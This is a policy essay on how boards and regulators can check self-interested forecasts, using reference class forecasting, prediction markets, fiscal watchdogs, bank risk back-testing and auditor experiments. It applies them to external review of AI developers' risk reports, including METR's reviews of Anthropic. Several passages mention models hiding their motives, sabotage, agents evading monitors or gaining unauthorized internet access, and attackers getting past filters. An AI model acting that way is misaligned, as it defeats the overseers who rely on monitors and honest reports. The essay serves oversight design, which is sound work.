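Protecting dissenters lets a board hear what its staff believe. But staff can all be wrong in the same direction, especially when they share an employer, a deadline and an interest in the share price. The board can also seek an estimate that doesn't come from the people doing the work. It can check how similar projects turned out, let employees bet on the result, or have an outside body make its own forecast.

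### What similar projects cost

Reference class forecasting predicts how a project will go from the results of similar past projects. It grew out of research by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on overconfident planning. Someone planning a bridge normally lists the parts of the job, prices each one and adds them up, which leaves out whatever they fail to imagine. A reference class forecaster instead bases the estimate on what comparable bridges ended up costing.

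Suppose a promoter estimates that a bridge will cost $100 million, and the government has records of ten similar bridges. One cost 5% less than its estimate and one matched it. The others overran by 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 45%, 55%, 75% and 110%. The average overrun is 38%, the same average that a 2002 study for the British Treasury found in 50 large public projects. Raising the estimate by 38% gives $138 million. The government can also choose a budget according to how sure it wants to be of staying within it.

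| Budget | Past bridges that would have stayed within it |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 2 of 10 |
| $130 million | 5 of 10 |
| $145 million | 7 of 10 |
| $175 million | 9 of 10 |

A budget of $138 million would have been enough for only five of the ten, because the worst bridges pull up the average.

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 British transport projects approved after the change. They cost an average of 5% more than their budgets, compared with 38% in the Treasury study. British officials set budgets that should have a 50% chance of being enough, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. Park also examined 68 American projects whose planners had not used the method. Officials there aimed for a 70% chance, but 53% of the projects stayed within budget.

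The fall from 38% to 5% probably overstates the improvement. The Treasury study covered public procurement in general, while 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads, which tend to overrun less than railways. On roads alone, the difference between Britain and the United States was not statistically significant at the usual level. The study also leaves out cancelled projects and any cost increases before the design was complete. A bigger budget reduces the overrun even if the road costs as much to build, so the results don't show that construction became cheaper. The method corrected the average, but individual British projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

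*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that reference class forecasting predicted both the cost and the duration of real projects better than the usual techniques did. But *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) argues that the method is inaccurate for very large public projects.

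Researchers also disagree about whether the method works on people who deliberately bias their estimates. Flyvbjerg, who brought it into transport planning, expected it to help little where political pressure causes the error. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce deliberate bias too, as long as an independent agency does the checking. The British results fit Kahneman's view, but a promoter who knows the rule can get around it. If the government always adds 38%, a promoter who wants a $100 million budget can submit an estimate of $72.5 million.

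The government can prevent this by ignoring the promoter's figure and estimating the cost from similar bridges. If those cost $200,000 a metre, a 600-metre bridge should cost about $120 million. The promoter may then argue that the bridge belongs with cheaper ones, so someone else should choose which bridges to compare it with.

### Letting employees bet

In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if something happens. Suppose a share pays $1 if the firm's new pump ships by June and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 70 cents means traders put the chance at about 70%. An engineer who thinks the chance is 40% can sell a share for 70 cents and expect to pay out 40 cents on average, a gain of 30 cents. The sale pushes the price down, so people at headquarters can see the engineer's doubts without the engineer having to contradict the boss.

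Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a large basic-materials company that they call Firm X. Google let all its employees trade, mainly on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals. Ford invited staff with relevant expertise to trade on weekly car sales and on which new features would appeal to focus groups. Firm X picked 58 employees and asked them mostly about the economy and commodity prices. The rewards were small. Google's prizes came to $25–$100 per active trader each quarter, Ford gave out a few $100 gift certificates, and Firm X's only reward was publicity for its best traders.

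The markets beat the alternative forecasts at all three companies. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in an earlier version of the paper, report that Ford's sales markets had an average squared error 25% lower than the company expert's, so if the expert typically missed by 1,000 cars, the markets missed by about 870. These markets covered only six models for 13 weeks, and a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the markets were no more accurate than the expert. At Google and Firm X, the competing forecasts were ranges that in-house experts had drawn up to set up the markets, and those experts may have taken less care than Ford's.

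The markets were also too optimistic, at Google about the company's goals and at Ford about new features. Members of a project's team and their friends made about 10% of the trades at Google and tended to bet on success. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), an earlier study of Google's markets, found that new employees tended to be optimistic and that the bias grew on days when Google's share price rose. The biases in Google's markets and Ford's sales markets faded over time, as experienced traders profited by betting against them.

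At Google, the market did bring bad news to executives. The company had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important project, and traders had bet heavily against the hire. One executive joked at a company meeting, "I am shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Google changed its plans for the job and filled it that quarter.

*Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (Marginal Revolution, 2015) praised the findings. According to the blog Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson replied that whether the markets had worked depended on what "worked" meant, because the companies had discontinued them. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting* (Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland, 2021) notes that Google has since started a new one.

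The setup at Google suggests why a firm might give up its prediction market. A market needs plenty of traders, but the most important questions are often secret, and Google left out projects it couldn't discuss with all its staff. Employees spend working hours trading for tiny prizes. A manager who has promised a June launch also has little reason to welcome a market on the company's home page that prices that launch at 20 cents. These reasons are inferences, and some markets may have ended because the enthusiasts who ran them moved on.

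### Forecasting the government's budget

Finance ministries gain from optimistic forecasts because predicting strong growth lets them promise a smaller deficit without raising taxes. Frankel and Schreger (2013), in *Over-optimistic official forecasts and fiscal rules in the eurozone*, found that 17 European governments overestimated their budget balances by an average of 0.5% of GDP one year ahead and 2.4% three years ahead. Euro members had promised to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Before the 2008 financial crisis, only one two-year-ahead forecast by a euro government showed a deficit above this limit. Actual deficits showed no such cutoff at 3%.

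Some countries have independent bodies that publish their own budget forecasts. Among euro countries already over the deficit limit, Frankel and Schreger found that governments' one-year-ahead forecasts were less optimistic by 2.7% of GDP where such a body existed. No European Union country was legally obliged to use the independent figure, so publishing a competing forecast may be enough to restrain the official one. This fits the laboratory finding that people pad their budgets less when the recipient knows roughly what the answer should be. However, Frankel and Schreger point out that countries that value honest forecasts may also be more likely to create such bodies.

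Later evidence of bias is weaker. Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, found that the average one-year error in forecasts from 27 countries up to 2019 was close to zero, though Greece's forecasts were too optimistic by about 2% of GDP and Luxembourg's too pessimistic by 1.75%. They compared forecasts with the first published results and looked only one year ahead, where Frankel and Schreger had also found the smallest bias. Results were still better relative to forecasts in countries where an independent body with a strong media presence produced or assessed the economic forecast.

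Britain went further in 2010 and handed the official forecast to a new body, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Before that, the Treasury made the forecasts and the chancellor (the finance minister) approved them. The Institute for Government, a think tank, describes those forecasts as consistently over-optimistic. HM Treasury (2015) reviewed the OBR and concluded that it had ended the perception of bias, though changing a perception is easier than improving accuracy. In a parliamentary answer published by Parallel Parliament, the government said the OBR's forecasts of growth and borrowing had typically been more accurate than the Treasury's. That claim relies on the OBR's own working paper, and the two periods had different economic shocks.

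The OBR's forecasts have also been optimistic. Its *Forecast evaluation report* (2023) acknowledges a tendency to overestimate growth and underestimate borrowing. Extracts from another OBR review, published by the financial news service MNI, describe its record as similar to that of other British forecasters. According to the IFS, a research institute, British borrowing has exceeded the median forecast three-quarters of the time over four decades. Taking the forecast away from an interested party removes a motive for shading it, but independent forecasters can still make the same honest mistakes.

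An independent forecaster can still depend on the government for money and staff. Curtice, Smith and Stone (2026) report in *The OBR* that only three of 35 independent fiscal bodies in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, make the official forecast. One of them, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has to negotiate its funding within the Treasury's allocation and relies on analysts in government departments. Its Dutch equivalent has about three times as many staff.

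### Comparable cases for AI

Security work at an AI developer has a large reference class. If a developer says it will finish an upgrade by June, a board can look at how late similar projects ran at other companies. Comparable cases are harder to find for a capability forecast.

One option is to extend a trend. METR estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But trends can break. OpenAI's log-perplexity began to fall much faster in early 2026, and someone who extended the old trend in January would have expected only about a seventh of the progress that followed. Trends are least likely to hold when AI is speeding up its own development, which is what regulators worry about most.

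A developer's past forecasts could also form a reference class. If its last five dated predictions took 1.4 times as long to come true as it had said, a reader could expect a capability promised in ten months to arrive in 14. But five predictions from one company are weak evidence, and developers seldom publish dated predictions with numbers. Catastrophic accidents have no useful reference class.

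An AI company could run an internal prediction market on, say, whether an outside tester will find that its next model crosses a capability threshold. Many employees would know something relevant, but many also own shares, and Google's experience suggests this could make prices too favourable to the company. If a test involved biological weapons, too few people might be allowed to know about it for a market to work.

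### When outsiders run the test

Outsiders can also measure a model themselves. METR tests how well models carry out long tasks and whether they could escape human control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests them for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The research institute Epoch AI tracks trends in AI and runs its own tests, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. The website LMArena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. The table compares some outside results with the companies' reported results.

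| What they measured | Company's figure | Outside figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath | Just over 25%, December 2024 | About 10%, Epoch AI, April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath | 26.3%, August 2025 | 24.8%, Epoch AI, August 2025 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena | 2nd place, April 2025 | 32nd place for the released version, April 2025 |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research | 4 times the output per person, staff median, March 2026 | About 2 times the earlier pace of progress, METR, October 2026 |

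The GPT-5 figures agree within the margin of error. In the other cases, the two sides measured different things. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, probably with more computing time, on an older set of problems, and its own chart also showed a lower score close to Epoch's. Meta had entered a version of its model tuned for conversation but released a different one. A reader who finds a gap should first check which version each side tested, with which tools and how much computing time.

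On the first three tests a high score was good publicity, so the company had an incentive to overstate what its model could do. In a risk report the incentive is usually to understate it, and an outside test may not correct for that. An outsider with a few weeks and unfamiliar tools will probably get less out of a model than its developer can. Better tools alone more than doubled the speed-up that Opus 4.6 achieved on Anthropic's coding test. If a developer reports that a model can't do something dangerous and an outsider also fails to make it do so, both may be underestimating the model, the developer because of its incentive and the outsider because of limited time and tools.

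Even a careful outside measurement can be imprecise. METR estimated in August 2025 that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 17 minutes. The uncertainty range was about one hour to nearly four and a half hours.

Outsiders may also depend on the companies they test. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this clearly only after o3's score had been widely reported, though it had kept some problems back to check later results. METR says companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them.

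### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried a closer arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the danger from AI agents that the companies were using internally. METR assembled the assessment itself, whereas an external review examines a case that the developer has already written. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, describes the process.

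1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning.
2. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication.

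The companies could comment on the draft but had no right to approve it, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. METR made small changes for accuracy or to add information. The work also covered each company's internal use of AI from 16 February to 16 March, so it didn't have to wait for a product release. Tests done before a release miss models that a company uses only internally.

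METR acknowledged weaknesses in its process. A company could withdraw without public notice until it approved some of its non-public information for publication. Companies could also remove or anonymize information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions. To keep good relations with the companies, METR rarely challenged redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor important to the overall assessment.

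The option to withdraw matters most when the findings are bad. If five companies join and one leaves after reading its private report, the public would see a report on four and have no way of knowing that a fifth took part. METR has not said that any company did this, but under this design the public would not know if one had.

The OBR's position shows what METR lacks.

| | OBR | METR's exercise |
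|---|---|---|
| Access to information | A right in law | By agreement with each company |
| If the other side pulls out | The public can see it | The public may never know |
| Checking its own past forecasts | The law requires it every year | No legal duty |

A legal right doesn't force a government to listen. In 2022 the British government left the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) out when it prepared the mini-budget, a large package of tax cuts. But investors and journalists could see that the OBR's forecast was missing and draw their own conclusions.

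METR could make withdrawal just as visible by naming the participants before testing starts. Some companies might then refuse to join, which METR was trying to avoid when it let participants withdraw quietly. But if one of four companies left, the assessment would still cover the other three, and a regulator would know which company to examine more closely.

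## Audit the report and compare it with what happened

Many decisions rest on the interested party's own report, even when the recipient also has an independent forecast. The recipient can check that report in two ways. An audit examines the evidence behind it. If the head of the pump division budgets for sales of 85 pumps, an auditor can open the order book, find signed orders for 70 and ask the regular customers what else they plan to buy. Back-testing compares past forecasts with what later happened. If the division beat its last five budgets by 12 to 18 pumps each time, headquarters has good reason to suspect that the sixth is too low as well.

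An audit can catch a bad forecast before anyone relies on it, but the auditor needs access to the evidence. Back-testing needs only past forecasts and their outcomes, though there have to be enough of them.

### How regulators check banks' loss estimates

Banks provide the fullest precedent for back-testing. Large banks trade shares, bonds and other assets on their own account, and regulators make them hold capital (shareholders' money to absorb losses) in proportion to the risk. Regulators can't easily judge the risk of thousands of changing positions, so they let banks use their own models. Each day the bank calculates its value at risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. A higher figure requires more capital, which the bank would rather use elsewhere, so it has a reason to understate the figure.

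The bank then compares each day's result with the reported value at risk. A loss larger than that figure is a breach. An accurate model should produce two or three breaches in a year of about 250 trading days. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, agreed on a rule in 1996 under which regulators scale the bank's figure up to a ten-day loss and multiply it by a number that depends on how many breaches occurred in the past 250 trading days.

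| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.4 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.5 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

Banks with more breaches also face closer oversight (CFA Institute, 2018). The green zone allows for bad luck, but an accurate model still produces five or more breaches in about 11% of years. It produces ten or more in only about three years in 10,000.

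Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million and its daily results follow a bell curve. The table shows what happens on average if the bank reports a lower figure. The last column leaves out the ten-day scaling, which is the same in every row.

| Reported value at risk | Expected breaches a year | Average multiplier | Reported figure × multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 2.5 | 3.05 | $305 million |
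| $88 million | 5 | 3.33 | $293 million |
| $70 million | 13 | 3.95 | $277 million |

The bank needs less capital when it understates its risk, even after the multiplier rises. The multiplier also stops at 4, so breaches after the tenth don't raise it further. The bank's incentive to report honestly therefore depends on the supervisors, who can investigate a bank in the red zone and make it fix its model.

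Breaches don't reveal a motive either. JP Morgan's multiplier went up after a run of breaches, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*. People close to the bank played this down because the rule sets the multiplier automatically, and bankers blamed market volatility caused by tariffs. A supervisor can partly test that explanation by checking whether banks with similar positions had breaches too.

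### Banks still understate their risk

Banks with less capital have more to gain from reporting low risk, so if they shade their reports, theirs should be the least accurate. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks significantly under-reported their trading risk when they had less equity capital. In their first draft (2014), a one-standard-deviation fall in a bank's equity led to three times as many breaches in the following quarter. Under-reporting was worse in banks with large trading operations and when the whole financial system was under strain.

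Some of this could be honest error. A crisis uses up capital and makes losses harder to predict, so breaches could follow a fall in capital even if every bank reported what it believed.

Loans made jointly by several banks allow a cleaner test, because each bank estimates the chance that the same company will default. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same loans. The pattern held after adjusting for lasting differences between banks, so it does not just reflect some banks being habitually optimistic. It was stronger for loans that were large, risky or hard for outsiders to judge. An earlier version, Plosser and Santos (2014), *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found differences in default probability of up to one percentage point across a bank's portfolio.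 A bank that expects 1% of its borrowers to default will hold much less capital than one that expects 2% of the same borrowers to default.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by the economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, similarly found that after regulators let German banks use their own models to estimate risk, the banks systematically understated the risk of their loans, and those with more to gain did so more. An earlier version of the paper found that banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, so they seem to have known these loans were riskier than they reported.

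A bank can report low risk without falsifying anything, because it must choose how to simulate losses and how many years of past prices to use, and several choices are defensible. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that reported risk differed systematically with such choices and that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. AI developers have similar freedom when they choose which tools to give a model in a test.

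A rule for back-testing has to define the result as tightly as the forecast. Suppose a bank reports a value at risk of $10 million, then loses $12 million on its positions and earns $3 million in fees the same day. If it counts the fees, its loss is $9 million and no longer exceeds the value at risk. Many banks used to include such income in their results.

### When shading stops paying

Suppose that shading a report brings a gain G, the recipient catches it with probability p, and the penalty is F. Someone who cares only about money compares G − p × F with the zero they would get from an honest report. Honesty pays when

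p × F > G

so the penalty has to exceed G / p. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) describes the trade-off for banks as lower capital requirements now against penalties later if supervisors detect the misreporting.

The probability p combines several steps. Suppose an AI developer can avoid a delay that would cost it $100 million by understating a risk. The regulator examines half of all reports, an examination finds the problem 40% of the time, and the regulator penalizes the developer in half of the cases it finds. Then p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%, and the penalty must exceed $1 billion to deter the developer. If the regulator examined every report, p would be 20% and the penalty would only have to exceed $500 million. A fine of $50 million would not deter the developer even if the regulator caught and fined every understatement. The risk of losing their jobs might still deter the people who write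 the report, because each of them gains far less than $100 million.

Honest reporters sometimes look guilty as well. If a share q of them get the penalty by mistake, an honest report costs q × F on average, and honesty pays only when

(p − q) × F > G

Suppose regulators fined any bank with five or more breaches in a year. A bank that reported $88 million instead of $100 million would pay the fine in about 57% of years, and an honest bank would pay it in 11%. Underreporting would raise the chance of a fine by 46 percentage points, so the fine would have to be a little over twice the gain from underreporting to deter it.

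In the budgeting experiments, many people turned down money to stay honest, so a smaller penalty may be enough in practice. A regulator would be unwise to count on that when the gain is large and many people share it.

*An Investigation of Monitoring Frequency and Slack Allowance on Reporting Honesty* tested audits in a version of the cost-report game at Virginia Commonwealth University. True costs ranged from $5 to $25, and participants could report at most $25. An automatic review covered 25% of rounds in one half of the 24-round game and 75% in the other, and some participants had the frequent reviews first. Under a strict rule, a review took away the slack if the participant had claimed more than 25% of what was available. Under a lenient rule, the limit was 75%. Participants knew only whether the limit was more or less strict and had to work out the percentage themselves.

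The only penalty was losing the slack, so F could never exceed G. If the true cost was $15, a participant could take up to $10 of slack.

| Limit | Rounds reviewed | Slack a participant could safely take | Average gain from taking all $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 75% | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Strict | 25% | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Lenient | 75% | $7.50 | $2.50 |
| Lenient | 25% | $7.50 | $7.50 |

Slack was lowest when participants started with the strict limit and frequent reviews, and it stayed low when reviews became rarer. Based on the figures above, someone who cared only about money should have started taking everything at that point. Perhaps participants had learned to be careful and saw no reason to test the limit again. Under the lenient limit, slack rose in the second half whether reviews became more or less frequent, probably because participants had discovered how much they could take.

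The researchers conclude that the participants managed their slack strategically rather than following a preference for honesty. The result suggests that a regulator with few auditors should concentrate them on a developer's first reports. But this is one laboratory experiment, and a company with lawyers would probably notice sooner than a student that the audits had stopped.

### Who chooses the auditor

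All of this assumes that an auditor who finds a problem will report it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported them to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could expect to lose the client.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under the new system for two years, and published the results as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

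1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant had no choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. A second team of engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that someone was aiming for a passing result. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. Plants then cut their pollution, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

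The experiment changed all the rules together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the plant, and the repeat visits gave them a reason to be careful. The repeat visits are the hardest part to copy in AI, because two competent reviewers may honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, while a second engineer can measure the same chimney a few days later.

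### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has published detailed reviews of three risk assessments by Anthropic, and each describes the terms of the review. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers automated research.

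| | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Sabotage, Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | Automated research (spring 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evidence | Full report, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Internal review, survey questions, signs of faster AI research |
| Nondisclosure agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
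| Anthropic could veto publication | No such power described | Yes | Yes |
| Changes Anthropic's check led to | None | METR reworded one minor point | None |

The access helped uncover a possible error that a reader of the public version could not have caught. In 2025 METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including one about how far training had rewarded or punished what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its motives. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Over the whole review, the number of problems on METR's list fell from 23 to 12 as Anthropic made changes.

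The 2025 review also depended heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. METR had asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, so it could look for contradictions. Anthropic invited volunteers and allowed METR to contact staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. METR also could not verify the company's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer model. These methods can find honest mistakes, but they would probably not catch a company determined to deceive.

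METR agreed in all three reviews that the risk was low or very low, though it did not always think that Anthropic had shown this. In early 2026 it wrote that it would have been less confident about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Its agreement about automated research also rested on evidence from after the release, because it found Anthropic's staff survey weak. So in both reviews METR audited the claim and also compared it with what had happened since the release. It could not make that comparison for a model used only inside a company, because there would be no public use to draw on.

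#### The power to veto

Under the nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked each review before publication. In 2025, METR understood informally that the check was meant to stop leaks, not to approve its conclusions. In 2026, Anthropic also had a general power to veto publication, which it did not use. METR says Anthropic had this power because the process was still a pilot. Only one point was reworded, in the Opus 4.6 sabotage review, because it revealed too much about how that model's training differed from its predecessor's. METR says none of its main conclusions depended on that information.

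A developer's veto over publication can matter even if it is never used. If a review has a 40% chance of finding a serious problem, and the developer would block half of the reviews that found one, the public has only a 20% chance of hearing about it. A reviewer who knows about the veto may also soften a finding to get it published. METR does not seem to have held back, since it openly criticized Anthropic's evidence on automated research. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout that it was conducting the reviews, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's check to removing confidential information.

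### Who can order a review at Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) changed its safety framework in April so that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Version 3.4 of the policy also requires a full review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the Trust or the executive in charge of the policy can each decide that the public version leaves out too much.

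Anthropic's reviewers also may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their organization's income and reputation should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. That appears to rule out the veto Anthropic held over METR's 2026 reviews, at least for a full public review. A review requested by the Trust, however, may be private.

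The Gujarat experiment suggests three questions to ask about any such arrangement.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, experiment | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | Anthropic, with the Trust's approval |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central fund | The policy doesn't say |
| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Not routinely | Yes, for a random sample | No rule requires it |

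Anthropic's approach is better than the old Gujarat system on the first point, provided the Trust is willing to refuse a reviewer. But the Trust is part of Anthropic's governance, and its power to request reviews does little if unused. After Anthropic published its August 2026 risk report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the Trust had not requested a review. The policy requires Anthropic to commission an outside check about once a year, but that check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its risk assessments were right.

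### How much an audit can promise

Two auditors can both agree with a company's report even if one read only a summary and the other spent a month inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it involves | Status, according to the proposal |
|---|---|---|
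| 1 | The best current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Starting point for developers of the most capable AI |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust and a wider range of systems and processes examined | Not yet feasible |
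| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The highest levels of the scale matter most for a report that someone may have deliberately slanted. If level 4 isn't feasible, no auditor can yet guarantee that a developer hasn't deceived them. METR's reviews seem to belong near the bottom of the scale, since Anthropic supplied most of the private evidence, but they had features the proposal recommends for audits in general, such as access to unredacted material and to staff.

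Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from choosing lenient auditors, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and new ways of paying for audits. They also propose a body that audits the auditors, which would do some of what the second team of engineers did in Gujarat. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organizations that assess AI models, including METR, which could gain from a rule requiring audits. Illinois has passed such a rule, which takes effect in 2028.

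Brundage and colleagues also argue that an audit should expire when its assumptions stop being true. If an auditor approves a model in March and the company then gives the model new tools, the approval may be out of date by April.

### Which claims about AI can be back-tested

Regulators can back-test a bank's forecasts because the bank makes about 250 a year and learns each result the next day. Some claims by AI developers can be checked almost as often and as quickly.

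Safeguard performance is probably the best place to start. Suppose a developer says that its filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. The developer's own logs are a poor test, since they record the requests the filter caught and not the ones it missed. An outside team can send 300 dangerous requests of its own. If the claim is true, about three should get through. If nine do, the claim is almost certainly wrong for requests of that kind, because a 99% filter would let nine or more through less than once in 200 such tests. The team needs to write new requests for each test, or the developer can train the filter on the old ones. It also has to check that the filter is switched on everywhere the developer says it is. Anthropic's filter, for example, had not been switched on for its contractors.

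The same method works for monitoring. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents already found. If a company claims that its monitor catches 95% of misbehaviour, a tester can plant 100 known cases and count how many it flags.

Dated capability forecasts can be checked within months. Before it finishes training a model, a developer could forecast the model's scores on 25 tests, giving each a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Four models a year would give 100 forecasts, and about 80 of the results should fall within their ranges. The 25 forecasts for one model will tend to miss together, much as the finance chiefs' forecasts for the same quarter did, so the 100 forecasts are weaker evidence than 100 independent ones would be. But if a developer's models repeatedly do better on dangerous-capability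 tests than it forecast, readers should raise its next estimate.

Developers rarely publish forecasts like these, partly because rivals would read them. A developer could instead give them to an outside body in a sealed file, which the body would open after the model's release. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic to make more predictions about model performance. In its review of Opus 4.6 a few months later, METR still found few testable predictions about long tasks, although Anthropic's March revision resolved a related complaint. An outsider has to run the final tests, because a developer that tests its own model badly can make a low forecast come true.

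Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to back-test a forecast of their probability. Banks have a milder form of this problem, because a model can forecast ordinary bad days well and still fail in a crisis.

A developer can break the estimate into parts and test each one, but the parts may not be independent. Suppose it estimates that an attacker has a 20% chance of getting useful help from an unprotected model, a 1% chance of getting past the filter, a 10% chance of escaping the monitor and a 5% chance of then carrying out the attack. Multiplying these gives 1 in 100,000. But if anyone who can get past the filter can also escape the monitor, the third figure should be close to 100% and the risk is about 1 in 10,000, even if the separate tests of the filter and the monitor were both accurate.

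Forecasts of small incidents are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophes. Feynman estimated the danger of the shuttle's engines from their record of serious faults, although none of those faults had destroyed a shuttle. An AI developer could forecast how many times in the next six months its agents will get unauthorized internet access or evade a monitor, and then publish the count. If it forecast one such incident and recorded eight, readers would have reason to distrust its estimates of larger risks too. However, a developer that looks less hard for incidents will find fewer and appear safer. METR's 2025 review recommended that Anthropic do more to collect and document incidents and share them with reviewers.

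## Set legal duties and penalties for false reports

METR could review Anthropic's risk reports only because Anthropic agreed to it. A government can require every developer to report, and can punish those that lie. A well-known argument in economics is that companies will disclose what they know without being told to, so it isn't obvious that a government needs to do this.

### Why silence should look bad

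The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose every pump on the market has a quality score from 1 to 5. Each maker knows its own score and can publish it, with proof, or stay silent. If buyers assume that a silent maker is average, with a score of 3, makers with a 4 or a 5 will publish. Buyers then know that silent makers have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so makers with a 3 publish too. That leaves scores of 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so makers with a 2 publish. Only makers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers know that silence means a score of 1.

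Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One participant saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second participant or withhold it, but could not lie about it. The second participant then guessed the number. The second earned more for a closer guess, and the first earned more for a higher guess. The first participants showed high numbers and withheld low ones. Many guessers did not allow for this enough and guessed too high when they saw no number, so the first participants earned more by withholding low numbers. The guessers became sceptical enough only after repeated feedback on their guesses.

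Readers of AI risk reports get almost no such feedback. The argument also assumes that a company can prove what it discloses and that readers know the company has the information. A developer can't prove that a catastrophic risk is "very low". If it publishes nothing about a dangerous ability, it may have found something alarming, be keeping the result from terrorists, or never have tested for the ability. A law can make silence easier to interpret by requiring the test, and it can penalize false reports.

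### What developers must report

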